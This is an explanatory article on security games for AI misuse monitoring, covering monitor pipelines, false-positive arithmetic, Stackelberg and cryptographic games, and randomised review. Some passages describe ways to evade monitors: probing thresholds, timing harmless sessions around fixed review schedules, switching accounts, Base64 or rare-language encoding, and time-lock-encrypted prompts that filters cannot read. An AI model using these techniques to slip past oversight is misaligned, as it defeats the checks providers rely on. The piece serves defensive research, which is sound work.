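# Security games in the monitoring of AI misuse

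## What is a security game, and how does misuse monitoring become one?

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender and an attacker. It specifies what each side can do, what each side knows, who moves first and what counts as winning. Cryptographers use security games to judge ciphers, and game theorists have used them to schedule airport patrols. Researchers now apply both methods to the newer problem of how a company that serves an AI model to the public can find the few customers who are using it to do harm.

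In misuse monitoring, the defender is the provider, the company that serves the model and monitors its use. The attacker is a person or group trying to get harmful help from the model without the provider stopping them. The attacker might want help with something as minor as bulk spam. At the other extreme, OpenAI plans for a user who develops a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, according to the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for its GPT-6 Astra model.

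Training a model to refuse such requests stops some attackers, but others find jailbreaks, prompts that get past the training. Providers therefore add a misuse monitor, a separate system that reads the traffic, scores how suspicious it is and flags anything above a threshold.

### From a request to a ban

A misuse monitor reads part of an exchange between a user and a model and gives it a suspicion score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by three choices: which part of the conversation it sees, at which messages it produces a score, and what function turns the text into a score. In the paper's experiments, scores run from 1 to 10. If the score reaches a set threshold, the monitor flags the conversation. A person then reads it and decides whether to refuse the request, restrict or ban the account, or dismiss the flag as a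 mistake.

The threshold is the provider's main dial. A lower setting catches more misuse, but it also flags more chemistry students and security engineers.

Real pipelines have more stages, and people enter later than in this sketch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. It sends those conversations to a slower model specially trained in safety policy, which places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it counts as high-risk. On the larger models, further classifiers monitor the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. These classifiers can pause an answer partway through while a separate check determines whether it may continue.

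All of that happens automatically. Human judgement comes in at the account level. Once an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a manual one. The user may then face extra monitoring, stricter blocks, the loss of sensitive capabilities or a ban. OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also combines automated classifiers with human review. In an older statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, Anthropic explains that rules and thresholds trigger automatic actions, while staff work through a prioritised queue, auditing the classifiers and settling edge cases.

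Blocks and bans serve different purposes because they happen at different times. Pramod and colleagues describe a simulated conversation with an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools. At message 14, the agent writes an email meant to trick people into giving up their passwords. It decides to send the email at message 25, and at message 68 it forwards what it has stolen to the attacker. If a monitor flags the conversation at message 25, the theft can still be prevented. A flag at message 71 is too late to prevent the theft, but it may still lead to a ban on the attacker's account. Pramod and colleagues therefore give a monitor credit only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the execution of the overall goal.

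### Ten harmful conversations in a million

A monitor's recall is the share of harmful traffic it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic it flags. Researchers often cap the false-positive rate and compare monitors' recall under that cap. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) calibrated a small activation-reading classifier to flag at most 5% of benign records of agents at work. It caught 93.1% of harmful excerpts, while a second language model that read the text caught 72.7%.

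Even with such figures, most flags are false when harmful traffic is rare. In 1,000,000 conversations, 10 of them harmful, a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 9 or 10 of the harmful conversations and about 10,000 of the others. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation at random has roughly one chance in a thousand of finding misuse.

In general, if a fraction π of the traffic is harmful, recall is R and the false-positive rate is F, then the share of flags that are correct is

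πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

When π is tiny, this is close to πR/F, and the false-positive rate matters far more than the last few points of recall. In the example, raising recall from 95% to 100% catches half a case more on average, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% removes 9,000 false alarms.

Someone has to read the flagged cases that remain. At five minutes each, 10,000 reviews take more than 800 hours, or about five months of one person's working time. The number of flagged cases a provider can examine is its review budget, and in practice this budget determines the monitor's threshold. A provider that can manage 500 reviews per million conversations needs a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, and has to accept whatever recall the monitor has at that threshold.

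Ten in a million is an assumption, and the true rate depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI forecast that about 86 in every million conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. At that rate, more than 99 of every 100 flags from the monitor in the example would still be wrong. Serious help towards a biological weapon is presumably much rarer than harassment.

Providers stack monitors in tiers to reduce these false alarms. Suppose a second monitor reads only what the first one has flagged, has the same error rates, and makes its errors independently. The 10,000 false alarms then shrink to about 100, and about 9 of the 10 harmful conversations are still flagged. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because both monitors can wrongly flag the same conversation. For example, a penetration tester, whom a client pays to break into its systems, sends requests that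 look like an attack to both.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how close real systems come to these numbers. OpenAI reports that its two-tier system on GPT-5.6 has a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, on test sets it made deliberately difficult. It gives no false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot work out how many of the flags are correct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card includes a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that measures both correct and mistaken refusals. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%.

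Recall is hard to measure because the provider has no list of the harmful conversations it missed. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) simulated a provider's traffic so that the true label of every user session was known. Lee's detector scored 0.993 out of 1 against the true labels, on a standard measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The same detector scored only 0.313 against the labels that a working safety team would have, so a provider that relied on those labels would have wrongly rejected it.

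Appeals give a partial view of the opposite error, wrongful bans. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned about 1,700 bans. This 3% success rate does not measure the false-positive rate, because some innocent users never appeal and some guilty ones do.

### Why error rates need a game around them

Recall is an average over a collection of harmful conversations, but a real attacker chooses what to send. Suppose harmful requests come in twenty equally common styles, and a monitor always catches nineteen of them and always misses the twentieth. Its recall is 95%, but this drops to zero against an attacker who knows about the twentieth style. A provider that quotes recall as evidence of security is therefore assuming something about what attackers know. Writing the situation down as a game makes that assumption explicit.

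The players are the provider and the attacker. Ordinary users supply the harmless traffic and suffer the false alarms, but they do not plan against anyone. The provider chooses the monitor, its threshold, which flags to review and what penalty to impose. The attacker chooses whether to attack, how to word the request or break it up, how many accounts to use and when to give up.

A security game also specifies what the attacker knows about the monitor. An attacker may know nothing, or may have learned a little from earlier bans. An informed attacker knows the monitor's design and decision rule but not its secret random draws. Cryptographers assume the same kind of attacker, following Kerckhoffs's principle. Payoffs measure how much the attacker gains from the harmful help and loses when an account is banned, and how much the provider loses through harm, reviewers' time and blocking honest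 customers. The provider usually moves first, because it must deploy a monitor before anyone can probe it.

### One reviewer and two doors

A simple example introduces the few terms game theory uses for such situations. A provider sells access to its model through a chat app and through an API, the interface that programmers use. Its one reviewer can watch only one of the two each day, and catches every attack there. The attacker also chooses one of the two. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker through the API and 1 through the chat app, and the provider loses the same amount.

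| | Attacker uses the API | Attacker uses the chat app |
|---|---|---|
| Provider watches the API | 0 | 1 |
| Provider watches the chat app | 3 | 0 |

The entries are the attacker's gains. Because one side's gain is the other side's loss, this is a zero-sum game.

A player's best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. If the provider always watches the API, the attacker's best response is to use the chat app, and the provider loses 1 every day. Always watching the chat app is worse for the provider, since the attacker then takes 3 through the API.

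The provider can improve on both with a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose that each day it watches the API with probability 3/4 and the chat app otherwise. An attack through the API then succeeds a quarter of the time and is worth 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 on average. An attack through the chat app succeeds three quarters of the time and is also worth 0.75, so the attacker can't expect more than 0.75 whatever it does. The attacker can guarantee itself 0.75 by using the API a quarter of the time and the chat app otherwise. Each strategy is a best response to the other, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. The attacker usually chooses the chat app, though it is the less valuable target, because the provider usually watches the API.

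The provider could publish the figure of three days in four without losing anything, but it has to keep secret which door the reviewer is watching today.

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy first, and the other observes it and responds. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose 1934 book described a firm that fixes its output before its rivals do. In the zero-sum example, committing first to the best mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts the provider, but it helps a great deal if one number changes. Suppose the attacker still gains 1 from an attack through the chat app but the provider loses 5, perhaps because the attack defrauds many customers for little profit.

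If the two sides choose at the same time, the provider still watches the API three quarters of the time in equilibrium, the attacker uses the API five eighths of the time, and the provider loses 1.875 on average. If the provider instead announces that it will watch the API with probability 0.74, and keeps to it, the API is worth 3 × 0.26 = 0.78 to the attacker and the chat app is worth 0.74, so the attacker chooses the API. The provider then loses 0.78 on average, less than half of what it loses when the two sides choose at the same time.

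The provider could not get this result without committing to a policy. Once the attacker had settled on the API, the provider would want to watch the API every day, and the attacker would foresee that and switch. The gain therefore depends on the attacker being able to observe the provider's policy and believing that the provider will stick to it.

In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to compute the leader's best commitment in general. For each action the follower (here the attacker) could take, their method finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make that action the follower's best response. It then picks the strategy that is best for the leader overall. A computer can do this quickly for two players and a known payoff table. The problem becomes much harder when the leader doesn't know which of several types of follower it faces, as is usually the case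 for an AI provider.

### Two traditions with one name

The two-door example is a simple case of what game theorists call a Stackelberg security game. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as follows. A defender with limited resources and a set of targets to protect commits to a pattern of protection, usually a random one. The attacker observes the pattern and picks a target. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if the target is protected and one for each if it isn't. Los Angeles International Airport, the US Federal Air Marshals Service and the US Coast Guard have all planned patrols this way.

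Kim and colleagues propose treating the oversight of AI in the same way, with areas of use such as medicine or coding as the targets and reviewers in place of patrols. The method would give a provider with 10,000 flags and time to review only 500 a principled way to divide its reviews and a reason to randomise them. The proposal is untested, however, and they acknowledge that the payoffs are hard to estimate. A solution is only as good as those estimates, and the two-door example showed how much a single payoff can change it.

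In cryptography, a game is instead an experiment that a referee, called the challenger, runs with an adversary. The challenger draws a secret key, answers the queries the rules permit, and checks at the end whether the adversary has won. The game doesn't involve allocating patrols or finding an equilibrium. A scheme counts as secure if no adversary within the stated limits can win noticeably more often than by blind guessing.

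In *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs* (2006), Bellare and Rogaway write the game as a computer program. One procedure sets up the secrets, others (the "oracles") answer the adversary's queries, and a last one returns the outcome. The adversary is also a program. Bellare and Rogaway trace the practice of arguing through a chain of such games to early work by Goldwasser and Micali and by Yao.

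Bellare and Rogaway's main result concerns triple encryption, which runs a cipher three times with three independent keys. The adversary has to distinguish this construction from a purely random scrambling of messages. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "1" in each case, so an adversary that cannot tell them apart has an advantage of 0. For the key and block sizes of DES, an old encryption standard, they proved that an adversary needs more than 2^78.5 queries to reach an advantage of one half, compared with 2^55 for single encryption. The bound covers every possible adversary, but it assumes an idealised model in which the underlying cipher behaves like a random one.

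*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) sets up misuse monitoring as a security game. The provider holds a secret key that determines what its detector looks for. The attacker knows everything else about the method, has unlimited computing power and can query the model without limit, but cannot query the detector. The attacker wins if the first harmful response it gets from the model goes unflagged. The score is the probability of evasion at a fixed false-positive rate, which equals one minus recall on traffic the attacker chooses.

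This precision about the attacker's powers is cryptography's main contribution to monitoring. Its proofs are harder to carry over. Aremu and colleagues, for example, measure evasion by particular attacks without bounding it for all attackers. Part of the difficulty is deciding who won the game. A program can check whether an adversary has guessed correctly about a cipher, but no program can determine in general whether a response was harmful, so experiments on monitors depend on labels and judges that are sometimes wrong.

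A provider can still use the two kinds of game together, because one produces numbers that the other uses as inputs. The zero-sum version of the two-door example assumed that the reviewer catches every attack at the watched door. Suppose a test in the cryptographic style finds that informed attackers get past the reviewer 20% of the time. An attack through a watched door would then be worth 0.6 to the attacker at the API and 0.2 at the chat app, instead of nothing. The provider's best mixed strategy would shift from watching the API 75% of the time to 87.5%, and the attacker's expected gain would rise from 0.75 to 0.9.

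## What should a provider assume the attacker knows?

The 20% evasion rate in the last example was for informed attackers. Attackers who had never heard of the monitor would probably evade it less often, and attackers who knew which sessions the reviewer would open tomorrow would evade it far more often. An evasion rate therefore means little unless the report also states what the attackers knew. Saying that they "knew the system" is too vague, because there are at least eight separate things to know about it.

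### What there is to know

| What the attacker may know | How it could find out | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a monitor exists | The provider's safety reports | A reason to disguise its requests |
| The usage policy | The provider publishes it | The line between what it can ask openly and what it must hide |
| The algorithm | System cards, research papers, former staff | An idea of which disguises to try |
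| The threshold | Repeated probing | How much suspicion it can afford to arouse |
| The parameters, the numbers that training set inside the monitor | Theft, or the provider's use of a monitor anyone can download | A way to rehearse attacks without risking an account |
| What ordinary traffic looks like | Using the product, public collections of chats | Harmless behaviour to imitate |
| The response to each attempt | Refusals, delays, bans | Feedback for the next attempt |
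| The monitor's random draws | A leak, or a predictable random-number generator | The sessions that nobody will review |

An attacker can know some things about a monitoring system and not others. For instance, anyone can learn a good deal about the algorithm from OpenAI's system cards, but the parameters remain secret.

An attacker can also learn some secrets by using the system. If a monitor blocks requests immediately, the attacker learns whether each one passed. If the attacker can vary a request gradually between a version that passes and a version that doesn't, each attempt halves the range in which the threshold can lie, and ten attempts narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. The attacker learns much less from a ban that arrives a week later, after two hundred requests.

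Security researchers usually summarize the list with a few labels. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full access to a model's internals, and black-box if the attacker can only submit instructions and observe the output. When the model is a monitor, a white-box attacker is the best-equipped version of the informed attacker and knows everything in the table except the random draws. A black-box attacker knows that the monitor exists, has read the policy and sees the response to each attempt. In a transfer attack, the attacker sees neither the parameters nor the responses. It prepares its attack against a substitute, such as a downloadable monitor, and hopes the attack also works on the real one.

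No single label fits the attacker in Aremu and colleagues' game, who can query the model but not the detector. The labels can also apply separately to the model and the monitor. For example, someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has white-box access to it, but may know nothing about the monitor on a company's hosted copy.

### The monitoring experiment

With the list in hand, a provider can write its situation as a cryptographic experiment, with the challenger as referee.

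1. **Setup.** The challenger trains the monitor, fixes its threshold and draws a secret random string.
2. **Disclosure.** The challenger gives the attacker whichever items in the table the provider has decided to assume it knows.
3. **Queries.** The attacker sends up to *q* requests from up to *k* accounts. After each request it sees the model's answer and any reaction that a real customer would see. A flag closes the account.
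4. **Outcome.** The attacker wins if it completes a harmful task in a run of requests that contains no flag.

The monitor must also respect a cap on false positives, since otherwise it could win by flagging everyone. Written out, a monitor M is secure at level ε against a class of attackers if

Pr[A wins] ≤ ε for every attacker A in the class, while Pr[M flags an honest session] ≤ α.

A value of ε is hard to interpret without α. A monitor that flags 1% of sessions at random meets a cap of α = 1%, and an attacker who needs only one session evades it 99% of the time. A monitor with ε = 0.95 at that cap is therefore barely better than chance.

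Pramod and colleagues pose almost the same problem for their benchmark. They maximise the probability of a timely flag on harmful conversations while flagging no more than 10% of benign ones. They also point to a weakness in the outcome step, where the challenger needs a rule for deciding which tasks are harmful. Any written rule is incomplete because nobody can list all harmful purposes in advance. They conclude that benchmark results probably overestimate safety, since a real adversary can always come up with something the benchmark doesn't cover.

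*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter definition for classifiers in general. The defender must make few errors on ordinary inputs and raise no alarm on them. If an attacker within a given computing budget makes the classifier err often, the defender must raise the alarm. A provider with a million conversations to read could not promise zero false alarms, so the monitoring experiment caps them instead.

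### Reviewing one session in ten

The disclosure step can matter a lot, as a small example shows. A provider can fully review 10% of sessions, and an attack needs 20 sessions, each containing something a reviewer would recognise as misuse. The provider could review each session independently with probability 10%, or review every tenth session of each account.

If 10% of sessions are selected at random, the attacker escapes selection in one session with probability 0.9 and in all of twenty sessions with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. Knowing the 10% rate doesn't help the attacker.

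Under the fixed rule, if an attacker sends twenty harmful sessions in a row from one account, a reviewer always reads the tenth. An attacker who knows the rule can ask for something harmless, such as a soup recipe, in sessions 10 and 20, and finish the twenty harmful sessions by session 22 without a reviewer reading any of them.

| Attacker's chance of escape | Doesn't know the rule | Knows the rule |
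|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of sessions | 12% | 12% |
| Every tenth session | 0% | 100% |

The fixed rule works better against an attacker who doesn't know it. If a provider thinks the chance of facing an informed attacker is *p*, it should expect attacks to succeed with probability *p* under the fixed rule and 12% under the random one, so it should prefer the fixed rule only if *p* is below about 12%. Few providers could defend an estimate that low for long, because one former employee, or one customer who patiently works out the rule, can spread it to everyone.

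Keeping part of the fixed rule secret helps less than one might expect. Suppose the provider still reviews every tenth session but starts the count at a random point. An attacker who knows this can place harmful sessions ten apart, at positions 1, 11, 21 and so on, and fill the gaps with harmless ones. The reviewer then sees either all of the harmful sessions or none, so the attacker escapes 90% of the time, but has to send 191 sessions in total. The 12% figure depends on the provider making a fresh random draw for every session.

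The attacker's chance of finishing also depends on how many accounts it has. If the attacker loses only one account when it is flagged and can restart the whole attack from another, ten accounts give it a 73% chance of finishing at least once. A provider that quotes the 12% figure is assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that the attacker gets only one try.

### One monitor against every attacker

The experiment requires a single monitor to work against every attacker in the class. It is easy to mistakenly establish the weaker claim that for each attacker, some monitor works. In the example of the reviewer with two doors, a reviewer who always watches the API catches every attack by someone who always uses the API, and the same is true for the chat app. But neither of these monitors stops both attackers.

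*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) draws the same distinction. If no single attack beats all defenders, then each attack fails against some defender, but possibly a different one each time. A provider has to deploy its monitor before it knows which attack it will face, so it needs one monitor that works against every attack. A researcher who trains a new detector for each published jailbreak, and reports that each detector catches its own jailbreak, has not shown that any one detector catches them all.

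Randomness closes part of the gap. A reviewer who tosses a fair coin each morning to choose a door catches either attacker half the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 generalises this to finite zero-sum games. Suppose that for every attacker, including those who randomise, some monitor succeeds with probability at least *v*. Then one randomised monitor succeeds against every attacker with probability at least *v*. In the example, *v* is one half, because no reviewer can do better against an attacker who also tosses a coin.

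The theorem doesn't account for the computation needed to run the monitor. The best mixture may range over an astronomical number of monitors, and the provider has to be able to draw from it. Gluch and colleagues use an older result that a mixture of comparatively few strategies does almost as well. In their game the defender publishes its model and its flagging rule but keeps a random string private, so it faces an informed attacker. Using the smaller mixture leaves a roughly quadratic gap between the two sides' computing resources in their result. For any learnable classification task, there is either an attacker with resources *S* that can fool every defender with fewer than about √*S*, or a defender with resources *S* that can withstand every attacker with fewer than about √*S*. If *S* is a trillion operations, √*S* is a million.

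The result is relevant to misuse monitors, which sort traffic into harmful and harmless, but its guarantees are too weak for a provider to rely on. At one setting of the constants, the attack makes every defender err on at least 21% of the attack's inputs, while the rates at which the defender flags attacks and ordinary inputs differ by at most 0.02. If that attack doesn't exist, then against every attacker the defence either errs on at most 54% of the attacker's inputs or flags them at a rate that differs from the ordinary rate by at least 0.001. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows when the order of "for every attacker" and "some monitor" can be swapped, and how much the swap weakens the guarantee.

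The proof needs each input to have one correct label, because the defence treats a disagreement between two classifiers as a sign of attack. The swap can fail when many answers are valid. Gluch and colleagues construct such a task, under several cryptographic assumptions, with a resource gap just below quadratic. No single attack on it beats all defenders, and no defence published in advance beats all attackers, but a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can still resist attack. The task is artificial, but it gives some theoretical support for pipelines that send suspicious conversations to a slower, more capable second monitor.

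### A general framework for AI security games

Villa and colleagues try to give AI the kind of definitions cryptographers have for ciphers. They describe any AI system as two procedures. One learns a model from data. The other takes a prompt and some context, such as a web page or an email, and returns a result. The attacker always chooses the prompt, and four flags specify the attacker's other powers.

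- *see_model* lets the attacker inspect the model, after a given round of training or at the end.
- *inject_learn* lets it alter the training data.
- *inject_infer* lets it write the context, for example by planting instructions in an email that the model will read.
- *black_box* lets it query the finished model before making its final attempt.

A predicate φ determines what counts as success. It is a yes-or-no test applied to the prompt, context and result together, and it returns "yes" if the result is correct, useful and harmless. Villa and colleagues state that φ is "not implementable", meaning that no program can compute it.

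They then separate completeness from security. A system is *p*-complete if, with nobody interfering, its results satisfy φ with probability at least *p*. Security concerns how much worse an attacker can make things. The attacker's advantage is

Pr[the attacker obtains a result that violates φ] − (1 − *p*).

If a system gives bad results 5% of the time without an attack and an attacker can raise this to 30%, the attacker's advantage is 0.25. A system is ε-secure if no efficient attacker with the stated flags has an advantage above ε. Completeness serves the purpose of the false-positive cap here, since a system could otherwise avoid harm by uselessly refusing every request. A further condition rules out trivial wins, such as training a model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

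Villa and colleagues' main theorem about system design covers a combination that resembles a monitored model, in which a "creative" system proposes a result and a "boring" one accepts or rejects it. If the creative system is complete and secure for one requirement (say helpfulness), and the boring system is complete and secure at judging another (say harmlessness), then the combination is complete and secure for both. A provider may therefore analyse its model and its monitor separately. They also prove that a common definition of privacy for training data, which forbids a model from revealing whether any particular example was in the data, conflicts with learning anything useful from those examples.

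The theorem gives no numerical guarantee for a deployed monitor, because it assumes limits on how often an attacker can defeat the model and the monitor separately. If an attacker can make the model violate its requirement at most 5% of the time and can fool the monitor at most 2% of the time, then a bad result gets through at most 7% of the time, the sum of the two. But nobody can establish these limits for a real system. They must hold for every efficient attacker, and a test covers only the attackers someone thought of. They also depend on φ, which no program can compute. A provider has to replace φ with human labels or another model's verdicts, and the theorem doesn't cover the errors that this introduces.

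The framework is also coarser than misuse monitoring needs. It judges one final result, so a campaign of twenty sessions fits only if someone packs it all into a single prompt and context. Once the combined system has finished training, *see_model* reveals the creative and boring parts together. The framework has no separate flag for an attacker who has downloaded the model but never seen the monitor.

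### Filters that cannot work

Villa and colleagues' theorem assumes that a good boring system exists. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no such system exists. They consider filters that sit outside a model and read its prompts or answers, as most misuse monitors do.

The main result concerns prompt filters. It assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to leave room for a hidden message. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are easy to create but take anyone else a set amount of computing time to solve, however many machines they use.

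In the best-known puzzle, the solver starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. If *n* is 77 and the starting number is 2, the answer after ten squarings is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. When *n* is hundreds of digits long, only the puzzle's creator knows the factors, so the creator can set a billion squarings and find the answer in a few thousand steps.

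The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits, which the attacker uses in place of random numbers to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent user's.

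Ball and colleagues prove three related results under different assumptions. In the table, a polynomial-time filter is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual meaning of "efficient" in cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| The filter reads | Power of the filter | Cryptographic assumption | Other condition |
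|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | None beyond those above |
| Prompts | Any polynomial-time filter | One-way functions | The attacker and the model share a secret key |
| Prompts | Any polynomial-time filter | Public-key encryption | The model has a public key, which the attacker uses |
| Prompts and answers | Polynomial time, possibly more than the model uses | Time-lock puzzles | The filter cannot consult the standard that decides what is harmful |

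All four results show that a model exists for which filtering fails. Ball and colleagues design their model to make filtering fail, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses tend to turn up in practice, and cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed only theoretical until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

The concession still matters a great deal for a provider, which trains its own model and has no reason to teach it to decode secret messages. The theorems refute the claim that a good enough outside filter can make any model safe, but they leave open whether a particular filter is good enough for a particular model. Villa and colleagues object to the result on answers. They read it as a construction in which the model and the standard of harm communicate through a covert channel that the filter cannot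 detect, and they argue that such a system would fail their completeness requirement.

A milder version of the same problem does occur, however. Villa and colleagues describe attackers who write a request in a rare language or in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. The model understands the request, but its safety training covered mostly plain English. The danger in both cases is that the model can understand requests that its safeguards cannot. First-tier classifiers that use little compute increase this danger, because a disguised request that they pass as harmless never reaches the slower monitor behind them. Monitors that read a model's activations may reduce it. These theorems assume that the filter cannot see the model's internals, so they don't cover such monitors.

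### Kerckhoffs's principle and its critics

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system "should not require secrecy" and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, explains the principle with a lock and a key. A thief who understands how the lock works should still need the key to enter. In game theory, this makes the contest a game of imperfect information, like poker between players who know each other's habits but not each other's cards. If the players don't know each other's habits either, it is a game of incomplete information.

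A provider has a technical reason to hide the key rather than the lock. A disguised program is harder to keep secret than encrypted data because it still has to run, and Pavlovic cites a proof that some programs inevitably reveal their code through what they do. A key is also easier to replace. A provider can draw new random numbers for every session with almost no effort, while a new monitor needs training and testing. The threshold, though only a number like a key, belongs with the lock if every customer faces the same one and can probe it.

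The worst-case assumption also has the practical advantage of remaining valid when attackers learn more. If a monitor works against attackers who know everything except the random draws, its provider doesn't need to revise its estimate of the monitor's effectiveness when an employee leaves or a paper describes the method.

Secrecy can deter well-meaning hackers more than malicious ones, according to *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026). The paper models hackers who choose which systems to search for flaws. Well-meaning hackers report flaws so that the owner can fix them, and malicious hackers exploit them. Closed systems are harder to examine than open ones. Malicious hackers tend to gain more from a flaw, so they are more willing to make the effort, and the people who study a closed system are disproportionately malicious. Park and Park prove that, with enough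 hackers in the game, a malicious hacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

The proof requires that some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems without loss to themselves, and it assumes that a flaw does no harm once it is reported. Misuse monitoring may not meet either condition. Outside researchers who probe a monitor risk losing their accounts unless the provider protects them. A provider that hears of a new disguise may have to retrain its monitor, or may find that it can't catch the disguise without flagging too many honest customers. Park and Park also examine only one of several arguments against obscurity. How much secrecy helps in practice has to be measured.

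Pavlovic objects that the principle credits attackers with too much. Shannon's attacker had unlimited computing power. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman made the attacker more realistic in the 1970s by limiting that power, and modern cryptography followed. But cryptographers still assume that the attacker will find any efficient attack that exists. Pavlovic calls this attacker an "omnipotent programmer". Real attackers have to think of the attack first, which can be hard even when the attack is easy to run.

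Pavlovic's example is a system that nobody could break without also producing a proof that P ≠ NP, a famous unproven conjecture in computer science. The system may well be breakable, but it could safely guard a bank account holding $1 million, because the proof would earn its finder a prize of the same size. He proposes to measure this kind of protection by the computation needed to derive an attack from a description of the system. He defines this measure but gives no way to calculate it for a real system, so a provider could not use it to justify a number.

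DVD copy protection relied on obscurity, since every disc had to carry its own key and the designers counted on users not knowing where to look. The encryption was so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key by brute force in 18 seconds. Most people never tried, but the few who worked out the system wrote software that anyone could run. Jailbreaks spread in the same way, so the skill of a typical attacker is a poor guide to the attacks a monitor will face. AI may also be weakening the limit that Pavlovic describes, since Park and Park report that AI tools have sped up the search for software flaws considerably and made it possible for more people.

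Pavlovic's other complaint is that cryptographic games let the attacker query the system but never let the system study the attacker. A defender guarding a wall has to cover every point, while the attacker needs only one gap. Once the attacker is inside, the defender has the advantage, because finding a single trace is enough and the attacker has to hide them all. A provider has this advantage more often than a cipher designer does, since the attacker's requests pass through its servers. The monitoring experiment fixes the monitor at setup, so the monitor can't adapt to what it learns about the attacker. Pavlovic's model of an adapting defender is only a sketch, and it assumes an attacker who takes every bait.

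The more harm a single attacker could do, the more the provider should assume that attacker knows. Against bulk spam, a secret rule that stops nine spammers in ten is worth having, and the provider can change the rule when the tenth tells others how to evade it. If one success could release a self-spreading exploit, the provider should plan for the best-informed attacker rather than the average one, and assume that the attacker knows everything in the table except the random draws. Keeping other things secret may still help, but the provider should not rely on it because those secrets may leak without warning.

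## Does keeping the monitor secret help?

A provider with more than one monitor can hide which one it has settled on. If it chooses at random, it can hide the probabilities, and it can also hide which monitor is reading a particular conversation. Hiding this last fact helps far more than hiding the other two.

### Two monitors

Suppose a provider has two monitors, A and B, but can run only one on each conversation. The attacker has to prepare a disguise in advance and tailors it to A or B. The table gives the disguise's chance of success.

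| | Provider runs A | Provider runs B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker prepared for A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attacker prepared for B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the provider always runs the same monitor and the attacker knows which, the attacker succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose instead that the provider runs A with probability *p* and B otherwise. A disguise prepared for A then succeeds with probability 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, and one prepared for B with probability 0.4*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.4*p*. The first probability rises with *p* and the second falls, and they are equal at *p* = 0.6, where both are 0.56. The provider can publish this value of *p*, because an attacker who knows it still succeeds only 56% of the time with either disguise.

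Hiding the probabilities helps only if the provider has chosen them badly. Suppose it runs A 90% of the time because A is cheaper. An attacker who knows this prepares for A and succeeds 74% of the time, while one who wrongly prepares for B succeeds 44%.

It helps to keep secret which monitor was drawn, because an attacker who learns this succeeds 80% of the time, whatever the probabilities of drawing each monitor. If the draw leaks in one conversation in four, the attacker's average success rate rises from 56% to 62%.

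Picking one monitor for good and keeping the choice secret beats a published lottery only if the attacker guesses badly. If the provider always runs B and the attacker tosses a coin to decide which monitor to prepare for, the attacker succeeds half the time, slightly less than the 0.56 under the lottery. But an attacker who prepares for A 40% of the time and for B otherwise succeeds with probability 0.56 against either monitor.

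The lottery is for monitors that are too expensive to run together. A provider with more money could run both on everything. A disguise would then have to pass both, so one prepared for A would succeed at most 20% of the time and one prepared for B at most 40%. Running both doubles the computing bill and can nearly double the false alarms, and attackers would start preparing for both monitors at once.

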